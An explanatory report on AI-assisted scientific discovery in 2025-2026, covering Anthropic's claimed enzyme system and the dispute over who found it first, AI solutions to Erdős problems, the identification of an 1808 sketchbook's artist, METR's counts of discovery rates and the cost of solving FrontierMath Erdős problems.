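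This goes further than earlier work with robot laboratories. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind used one to make 36 of the 57 materials people had chosen as targets. Here the machine chose the reaction, although the researchers had told it to look for a new reagent and a one-pot method. People also worked out why the first round failed, and without that the second round might have repeated the mistake.

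The main difficulty in this project was the laboratory work, not the reading. The system produced its idea within three days and planned hundreds of experiments in half an hour, but running the reactions and working out what had gone wrong took most of the month. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports, however, that the system misinterpreted some of the papers it cited.

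### Who found the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that its model Claude found the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

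Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to search DNA databases, rather than papers, for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They narrowed these down to 20 worth a closer look. Beside one of them, in viruses that infect bacteria, an agent found a series of short repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the combination ART.

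Other scientists had already described the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims that Claude seems to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes the tests that followed. Anthropic's researchers reanalyzed data from a 2022 experiment in which other scientists had recorded the RNA that one of these viruses makes during infection, and found many small RNAs made from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria, which also made small RNAs from them. They haven't shown that the enzyme works, that it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system might be a new way to edit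 genes, but there is no evidence yet that it edits anything.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" in an email quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that, by his account, the group had been sharing its research with Claude.

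In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the related RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had used Claude regularly for three years and had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

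NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The overlap in the data proves little, because anyone checking whether the repeats produce RNA would look for a public experiment on a virus that has them. Anyone could also have found the repeats in the databases. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups were searching in this area.

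However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's training data, and a model trained on Mestre's drafts might recognise the repeats as important with no sign of where it had learned to do so. Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty with Aletheia's answers to Erdős's problems, but here the possible source was unpublished, so a search of the literature wouldn't find it.

A version of the time-sliced test could settle much of the dispute. Anthropic could give the same databases and instructions to a model whose training ended before Mestre uploaded his drafts, or an independent group could run the same test on another company's model. If those models also found the repeats, Claude would not have needed his work to find them. If they repeatedly failed, his suspicion would look stronger, although an older or different model might also fail because it is less capable.

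If Mestre's account is correct, a group in Copenhagen found the system before Claude did, even if Claude found it independently. By September 2026 the group had known about ART for several years, but the system was still new by the standard Swanson and Smalheiser used, because nobody had described it in print.

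## Old answers and new ones in mathematics and archives, 2025 to 2026

Mathematicians can consult a list of open questions posed by Paul Erdős, while a biologist who wants to know whether an enzyme system is new has no such list. Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions across many sources. In 2023, Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that gives each problem a page with a status, such as "open" or "solved", and a discussion thread. By 31 October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. Anyone can give one of these problems to a language model, and anyone who knows of an earlier solution can post it in the thread.

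### Solutions already in print

The first successes came from finding results that had already been published. Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for checking the literature. When he entered one of the problems, "it just told me there was a reference", he recalls in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from his academic post to work at OpenAI. Their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* lists published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved, and partial results on ten more.

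In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, so the problems were not unsolved. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with the answer, and Weil deleted the post.

The publicity brought many more people to the site. Scientific American reports that AI tools then helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature. In other cases, mathematicians and the models they used combined existing theorems into new or better solutions. In a passage that Human Progress reprints, the magazine also reports at least two original proofs produced with little human input.

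### Thirteen answers out of 700

Google DeepMind's study of Aletheia is the best record of how such results divide, because it counted the failures too. The team ran the agent from 2 to 9 December 2025. Most of its answers were wrong or missed Erdős's meaning, and Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 good ones into four groups.

| What Aletheia did | Problem numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |
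| Worked out a solution that turned out to be in print | 397, 659, 1089 | 3 |
| Solved one part of a problem with several parts | 654, 935, 1040 | 3 |
| Solved a whole problem | 652, 1051 | 2 |

Seemingly new answers therefore came from five of the 700 problems, or 0.7 per cent, and only two of those answers were complete.

Problem 705 is the clearest example of retrieval. It concerns points on a sheet of paper, with a line joining every pair exactly one unit apart. Erdős asked whether three colours are always enough to give joined points different colours, provided that the drawing contains no short loops. Paul O'Donnell proved in 2000 that some drawings need four colours, however long the shortest loop has to be. Aletheia cited this theorem, which shows that the answer is no, and added only a few obvious deductions.

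Aletheia worked out its answer to problem 1089 without citing a source. The team then traced the answer to the passing remark from 1981, in a paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai on sets of points with only a few different distances between them. The paper appeared in the first volume of the journal *Combinatorica*, which also printed one of Erdős's lists of problems.

The answer to problem 652 was the only recombination among the five seemingly new answers. The most original answer was to problem 1051, on whether the sum of a certain kind of rapidly converging series must be irrational. Aletheia discarded the early terms and applied a known test for irrationality to the rest. Feng and colleagues recognised the technique as classical but could not trace the whole argument to any earlier proof. Mathematicians later generalised the argument in a research paper, with help from Aletheia and another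 Gemini system.

The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard, and that the right expert could easily have answered any of them. This makes the results less valuable mathematically, but they keep most of their practical value because there are few such experts and most of them have more important work to do.

### Problem 728

Many people regarded the solution of Erdős's Problem 728 in January 2026 as the first real case of an AI solving one of his questions by itself. The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b larger than n by an amount that grows like the logarithm of n.

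Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the proof came about. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. He had based its input on an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. But the problem as posted online was too vague for anyone to be sure what Erdős had intended. GPT-5.2 Pro then produced an argument for the stronger version that people on the site thought he meant, and Aristotle turned it into a formal proof on 6 January. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again the same day to simplify the proof.

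The proof chooses a = m, b = m + k and n = 2m. After some cancelling, the problem becomes one about the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. A nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer's gives the prime factors of that number:

power of a prime p that divides the number of ways = carries when adding m to itself in base p

When m = 5 and p = 3, m is written 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to 12 produces two carries. There are 252 ways to choose 5 things from 10, and 252 is divisible by 3² but not by 3³, which matches the two carries. In the proof, a counting argument shows that infinitely many values of m produce enough carries for every small prime at once.

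Carl Pomerance had already used very similar methods in a 2014 paper, and after the AI proof he showed in a short note that they also settle problem 728. Barreto, one of Feng's co-authors, says the arguments for three other problems he helped to solve with GPT-5.2 Pro (205, 401 and 729) also closely follow earlier human ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes 728 as open but minor, and the theorem itself seems to have been new.

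### Tao's warnings

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called problem 728 a milestone. He noted, however, that the AI had needed some feedback after a first attempt and that people had already proved similar results by similar methods. Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős's problems, with warnings about how to read it.

The problems differ enormously in difficulty. Many specialists have failed to solve a few famous ones, while many others have hardly been tried. A problem can stay open for fifty years because hardly anyone has worked on it, so its age is a poor guide to its difficulty. Most of the problems have also not had a thorough literature search, so their "open" labels are provisional. In January 2026 Tao also saw a trade-off in the results so far, in which solutions that AI had found entirely by itself tended to be short and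 to follow a standard technique.

Counting entries on the wiki is also misleading because they record different kinds of work, as Jiang and colleagues point out. One system they describe, LeanMarathon, translated seven theorems from two existing papers into Lean, covering four Erdős problems. The translation is useful because a computer can now check every step, but the theorems were already known.

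### Results that specialists wanted

Later in 2026, models began to answer questions that mathematicians cared about. Problem 1196 concerns *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Liam Price solved it by giving the question directly to a GPT model. People who had tried before began by restating the problem in terms of probability. The model kept to the original wording, though according to Tao its solution still contained an unstated link between numbers and probability, Nature reported. The new element was the model's route to the answer, which specialists had passed over. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, found this one "reasonably interesting". Price, Tao and six others have since taken the problem further in a paper.

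The unit distance conjecture was a much more important problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a large number of points are placed on a plane. In a square grid with one unit between neighbours, each point away from the edge has four partners at that distance. If the unit is five grid steps long, each has 12, with four along the grid lines and eight in slanting directions, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other choices of unit give still more partners as the grid grows, though the number rises slowly. Most mathematicians came to believe that grids like these were essentially the best arrangement.

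On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grids by a factor growing as a fixed power of the number of points. If the power were, say, one-hundredth, a million points would gain only about 15 per cent, but with enough points the gain would exceed any limit. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, according to the company's statement as reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*.

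Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the solution a milestone, and Litt said it was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem*, 2026). However, several experts saw similar ideas in earlier work, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption*. If they are right, the model combined known ideas in a way that specialists had missed for decades. That would still be a far greater achievement than solving problem 652, although both might count as recombination.

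Google DeepMind also has proofs for nine Erdős problems, checked by the software Lean. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is original, so someone who knows the field still has to read them and judge how much of each is standard.

The Jacobian conjecture raises the same question about a single example. It concerns maps that move points using only addition and multiplication, such as the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another map of the same type undoes this one by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture held that whenever a map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of this type undoes it.

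On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the conjecture is false. A headline in The Conversation, listed among the references of *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), referred to a "tiny social media post" that had mathematicians rethinking AI. A counterexample can be equally short, since it needs only a map with a constant determinant and two points that the map sends to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check the determinant and the two points, but the check doesn't show whether the example came from a known technique, a new idea or a lucky search.

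Perhaps nobody can yet judge the method behind one of the year's largest claims, an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and says that all the function's important zeros lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic claimed that more than two-thirds of them do, in work cited in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the historian Mark Humphries (2026) writes that the proof checker Lean can verify the proof but that experts have yet to understand it. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis had already warned of this. Mathematicians usually learn something from a new proof that they can use elsewhere, but a proof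 they can't follow may teach them little beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

OpenAI's October release posed the opposite problem because there was far too much to read. The Next Web reported that the company had published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said that the rest could contain errors. It soon withdrew the three that depended on a sign error. Readers would have to check each manuscript separately to learn whether the model used known methods. If one specialist spent a week on each, checking the argument and looking for earlier versions of it, the job would take nearly fourteen years.

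### Proving that nobody got there first

A failed literature search does not prove that no answer exists, and the Erdős problems show that there are many places where a search can miss one. Some answers even predate the problems they solve. Marshall Hall mentioned a counterexample to Problem 707 in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem, so a search limited to papers citing the problem could not have found it.

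Other answers are in places where researchers seldom look. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found the same simple counterexample to problem 397 that Aletheia had found. Somebody then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for students hoping to represent China at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A 1999 paper recorded that Carl Darby and René Schipperus had both solved problem 591. Darby never published his answer, and Schipperus published a stronger one about ten years after that paper.

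Erdős himself lost track of some answers to his own problems. When people on social media announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved problem 333, Aletheia had already found a solution in a 1977 paper by Donald Newman and Erdős, according to Feng and colleagues.

Nearly all these difficulties arose with Problem 75. Aletheia answered it by applying a theorem from 2020. Another Google model proved a stronger version, which Erdős had posed in a 1995 paper. The team later found essentially the same proof in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two colleagues, and could not easily tell from the model's logs whether it had derived the proof or reproduced it from its training data. Outside experts then pointed out that the 1995 paper had misstated the problem, so the model had proved a version that nobody intended to pose.

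AI systems can help look for earlier solutions, as Aletheia did with problem 333, but people have to check their output. For problem 1105, Aletheia cited a real result but invented its publication details. The work was still unpublished, and Bloom's site already mentioned it.

AI systems rediscover old results more often than mathematicians do, and the choice of problems explains much of the difference. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems, 60 of them with forgotten solutions, and 100 hard ones, five of them with forgotten solutions. A model that can solve only the easy problems will repeat old work 60 per cent of the time, even though only about a third of the whole list is already solved. Three of the eight correct answers that Aletheia worked out for itself were rediscoveries, which fits this pattern.

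The same reasoning makes novelty easier to establish for famous problems. Specialists had been following the unit distance problem for eighty years, and all of them would have had to miss an earlier published solution. But this is evidence only that the answer is new. The ideas used to reach it may still come from a paper that the model has read and the specialists have not.

### An anonymous sketchbook

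Historians also have open questions whose answers may be in a library. In 2022 Humphries, who works on the fur trade at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, came across an anonymous sketchbook in the catalogue of Yale's Beinecke Library. It records a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Thirty-four of its 84 pages have drawings or watercolours, and some are the only pictures of places that disappeared a few years later. Hundreds of boats made the trip every year, so thousands of people could have been the artist. Only three of the drawings have dates. Humphries spent many hours trying to identify the artist, without success.

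In autumn 2026, Humphries had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. He gave it the images and asked who might have made them, a task he thought impossible. His prompt, which Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric* reproduces in translation, mentioned two names he had never followed up, Kendall and Berczy, both of which were false leads. After 22 minutes the model named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, vicomte de Chabot, a minor French nobleman who had left France during the Revolution and spent most of 1808 in Canada as a British officer. Humphries had never heard of him and thought the answer too improbable to be right.

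unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026) sets out the chain of sources. The model used the dated drawings to rule out Kendall and Berczy. It then went to the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant, who had noted Chabot's departure from nearby Lachine (the date is in Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis*). A volume of letters published about a century ago took the trail on to Fort St Joseph, on Lake Huron. Finally, the model found a footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis by Juliette Reboul, who was studying noble families that fled the French Revolution and had no particular interest in furs. The footnote mentioned a diary of Chabot's journey.

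Cleveland State University has the diary on microfilm, and the model suggested ordering a copy to test its answer. When the scans arrived, Humphries found that the dates were consistent.

| Date in 1808 | Document | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June | Frobisher's diary | Chabot leaves Lachine |
| 8 June | Sketchbook | Drawing of Chaudière Falls, in present-day Ottawa |
| 11 June | Sketchbook | Drawing of the mouth of the Rivière Creuse |
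| 18 June | Chabot's diary | "I took a sketch", followed by a description of the view of Fort St Joseph |

The sketchbook has an undated drawing of exactly that view. The handwriting also matched. Both the captions and the diary have capitals that stretch forward under the line and long-tailed d's that curl back over the word.

The dates alone do not prove that the book is Chabot's, because everyone in his canoe was in the same places on the same days, and a companion could also have drawn the fort. The handwriting ties the book to Chabot himself. Humphries made that comparison already knowing whose handwriting he hoped to find. The evidence is strong by the usual standards for an anonymous work, but it would be stronger if someone who did not know the theory compared the handwriting and also found a match.

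Nobody has published one yet. *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) reports that Yale's catalogue still listed the artist as unknown in late November. A Yale librarian whom Humphries contacted welcomed the discovery, but the university had taken no formal step and did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网's secondhand account, *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026).

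No source said that Chabot had made the sketchbook, so naming him was a recombination. As with Swanson's fish oil, the answer came from connecting two groups of writings whose readers did not overlap, here those on the fur trade and on exiled French nobles. Finding the diary was retrieval, though hardly any specialist could have asked for it. According to Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), the only other trace of Chabot that Humphries found was in the journal of a fur trader, George Nelson, who had heard that a Count Chabot once visited Fort William.

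Humphries repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which named the same man in about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. Getting the same name from another company's model makes it less likely that the first model made a lucky guess. If Humphries ran the test after announcing the discovery, Fable might have found the news online, but then it would probably have mentioned the diary too. But without the diary, Humphries would have had a plausible name and no good way to confirm it.

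TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* reports Humphries's admission that the first model's workings are not entirely clear. The chain leading to Chabot is partly an explanation given afterwards, and the model may have found the sources in a different order. In a post reproduced in Twitchy's *She MAD! Howard Prof Trashes Fellow Historian's Discovery* (2026), Humphries describes the model as working forwards from the few facts in the sketchbook and backwards from everything known about British North America in 1808. He grants that this could be called a product of "enhanced search capabilities", but stresses that the model ran the whole investigation while he fetched the copies.

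He says on his blog that a person probably could not have done it, but he told Business Insider that a human could have carried out the same investigation. The two statements are compatible if the obstacle is time. The documents the model consulted contain hundreds of names, and he thinks checking each one by hand would take years, which few historians would give to a little-known sketchbook. The Erdős problems that Aletheia solved had gone unanswered for much the same reason.

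Humphries sees the case as evidence that AI discovery is spreading from mathematics to fields without definite answers. But he was asking who drew some pictures, which has a definite answer that one diary could provide after he ordered scans and waited a short time. A historian who asks why the fur trade declined can't order a document that settles the question. The find may still help with such questions once fur-trade historians read Chabot's diary, which runs to about 162 pages, and the attached extracts from North West Company papers that were destroyed long ago.

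## The pace and price of discovery in 2026

Companies choose which AI discoveries to announce, so impressive announcements don't show that discoveries in general are being made faster. Showing that requires counting all discoveries, from both before and after AI could help. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published counts for three fields with long public records: computer security, mathematics and the design of faster algorithms.

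The study defined a discovery as any advance in public knowledge, including a more efficient version of an old algorithm. AI agents gathered and analysed the records, and the researchers looked for a change in slope around January 2026. They paid less attention to whether people or AI had made each discovery, because AI that only helps people should also raise the total. The researchers checked the agents' work but warn that mistakes probably remain.

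These counts cover only the output of research, so they can't show whether research productivity has risen.

### Flaws in software

The sharpest rise is in security vulnerabilities, which are program flaws that an attacker could use. The table gives METR's counts for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet traffic), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The last column assumes that reports keep arriving at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

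| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | About 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | About 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | About 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | About 2.5 times |

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws at OpenSSL. Only 26 of the reports at Microsoft, or 1.3 per cent, mention AI, though some people may have used it without saying so. Companies worried about AI attacks may also have paid for more searching without AI.

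Some of the extra flaws were not trivial. At cURL, the number rated above "low" severity rose from 2 to 14, though only 3 of those 14 show any sign of AI involvement. Across the records that rate severity, serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones.

The security company VulnCheck counted 45 per cent more new vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited. That gap could still close, because attackers may take months or years to exploit a vulnerability.

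### Mathematics and algorithms

Mathematics has no register of new theorems, so METR looked at lists of open problems. One list, kept by the mathematician Ben Green, has about 100 problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 they had solved all or part of three more, two of them with AI. At the earlier rate, the chance of three or more solutions in that time would be about one in nine, so the list is only weak evidence of acceleration. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry gives no sign of acceleration. Thirteen of its 17 solutions date from 2010 or earlier, and nobody credits AI with any of the 17.

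There are enough Erdős problems to show a trend, and METR's chart of solutions rises in 2026, with a burst credited to AI. But the dates of the solutions are unreliable. Thomas Bloom's website records when he changed a problem's status, which may be decades after somebody solved it, and he warns against using those dates to measure the pace of solutions. METR instead used the year of the paper cited for each solution, and calls the result very weak evidence. The chart also rises in 2024, which the researchers can't explain, so something other than AI may be affecting it.

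In the third field, METR followed seven records of improvements to algorithms and found no clear change of slope in any. The most carefully measured record is for Stockfish, a free chess program. A tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, so faster hardware can't affect the score. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. The only change credited to a language model made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

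AI has set records in some of the other contests. The company Hiverge used its system to cut the training time of a small image classifier from 2.59 seconds to about 2 seconds, but people had made improvements of that size before.

Some of the seven series can provide little evidence about 2026. The figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, stop at 2025, and nobody has broken the record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia since 2023. AI could also be helping somewhat even where the trend is steady, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, as with computer chips.

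Even so, the researchers had expected more. In January 2026, another team reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried, with a simple model and very little computing. If improvements are that easy to make, people should be breaking the public records faster.

### Why only some records moved

METR suggests four possible reasons. People may have spent more on looking for security flaws; Anthropic alone has promised up to $100 million of free use of its model Mythos Preview for this work. Language models may be better suited to some kinds of discovery than others. Companies may be keeping their discoveries secret. Or the records may be too poor to show a real acceleration.

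Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the apparent lack of progress in AI research itself. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, and companies may have found larger savings since without announcing them. But secrecy can't explain the lack of progress in Stockfish, whose developers publish every change. Low spending might, since a better chess program wouldn't make much money. Low spending is a worse explanation for nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked that people had used a great many tokens on it with "not much coming out of it yet".

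How easy a result is to check may also matter. Someone who thinks she has found a flaw in a program can often check by attacking her own copy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a faster algorithm is easy to check too.

### What a solved problem costs

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for the price of AI discoveries, because it includes the failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, and he picked 68. At a minimum, a person's solution to each problem had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

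An AI system gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help. The attempt ends after 72 hours or $300 of computing. The system can't go online, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Four of the five models tested solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247.

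Those two prices leave out the other 66 attempts. The fuller calculation is:

cost per solved problem = spending on all attempts ÷ number of problems solved

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, it solved five of the 68 at a total cost of more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

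The $20,000 is a corrected figure, the amount the run would have cost if every attempt had stopped at $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test measured spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the technical paper on the test, reports that the attempts that reached the limit had actually used $545 to $572 each. The whole run must therefore have cost about $37,000. The extra spending also produced a third solution, for $405, which doesn't count towards the score. Counting it, the run produced three solutions at about $12,000 each.

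None of these averages is the price of a typical discovery, even within the test. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, and problem 126 in all four. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, cost $405 to solve in one attempt and $1,384 in another, and two further attempts failed. On 56 of the unsolved problems, 172 attempts produced nothing, so a mathematician who spent $44,000 on one of them might well end up without a solution.

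Requiring proofs in Lean probably makes the figures too high, because a model may find a correct argument and then use up its budget formalising it. Epoch AI cites the unit distance proof, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

The figures also leave out the cost of training the model, the work of the mathematicians who posed the problems and identified the important ones, and the work of understanding the answers. These omissions make the figures too low. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, but thinks people will need some time to properly understand the hardest. Outside mathematics, researchers would usually have to pay for experiments as well.

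The prices are also going out of date quickly. According to the *FrontierMath Erdős* web page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

### The attempts that nobody reports

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI claimed that it had spent less than $2,000 on each, at the prices of its older model, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Willison added that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

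The price per solution depends on how many problems OpenAI tried, a missing number that can't be worked out from the published proofs. If OpenAI tried only the ten problems it solved, each solution cost at most $2,000. If it tried 200 and spent $2,000 on each, the ten solutions cost an average of $40,000.

Other evidence suggests failures are common. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up in January 2026. It showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, with most successes on easier problems. Models have improved a lot since then, but people now give them harder problems too.

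A fair comparison of AI with earlier research also has to include the cost of failures. The spending in Eroom's law, for example, includes money spent on drugs that failed. Comparing that full cost with an AI price that covers only successes would make AI look cheaper than it is.

### Scientists who use AI

Another approach is to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) does this using 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 per cent.

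| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many | – |
| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many | – |
| Expected time before leading a project | 7.33 years | 8.70 years |
| People on a team | 5.57 | 6.90 |
| Range of topics | 4.63 per cent narrower | – |
| How often papers citing the same work cite each other | 22 per cent less | – |

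To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a list of 768 coordinates, much as Word2vec does with words. They drew a batch of papers, averaged their positions, and measured the distance from that average to the farthest paper. One very odd paper can make a batch look broad, but the team drew 1,000 batches in each field, and a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed narrowing.

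The narrowing seems to arise because scientists used AI most on topics with plenty of existing data. A topic's popularity and funding made almost no difference. Hao and colleagues worry that questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began, will be neglected. Swanson's kind of discovery might suffer too, because papers that respond to the same AI study often don't cite one another, even when they cover nearly the same topics.

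Jones attributed the long growth in team size to the burden of knowledge, but teams using AI were smaller than other teams. Most of the difference was in junior researchers. Teams using AI had an average of 1.99 members who had never led a project, compared with 2.89 in other teams, and 3.58 experienced members, compared with 4.01. AI may be doing work that junior researchers used to do, or scientists may use AI mostly in computer-based projects, which need fewer people than laboratory work.

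It is also unclear how much of the success comes from AI. Ambitious scientists at rich universities may adopt new tools first, and they would publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, but they accept that they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. Most of the papers also used older methods, such as programs that classify images, so they are weak evidence about agents that read papers and propose hypotheses.

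### A result that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted a paper that seemed, for a few months, to offer much better evidence. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product innovations than teams without it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank, the Congressional Research Service, The Economist and The Wall Street Journal all referred to the paper.

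In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper. *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said they had reported their concerns to the university and that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT kept the results of its review confidential, citing student privacy law, so outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong.

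The episode removes what had looked like some of the most direct evidence that AI helps in materials laboratories, though it doesn't show that AI fails to help there. Acemoglu and Autor went public because the paper was already influencing forecasts of AI's effect on science, and someone has to correct those forecasts when a source turns out to be unreliable.

### More papers to check

Checking takes longer when there are more papers. In 2025, mathematicians posted an average of 368 combinatorics papers a month on arXiv, the site where they share work before publication. They posted 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July, according to METR. If the number of qualified referees has stayed the same, each now has about twice as much to read.

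*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, June 2026) found that the number of papers on arXiv's AI list had more than quadrupled in recent years, but that any acceleration in most other fields was small and recent.

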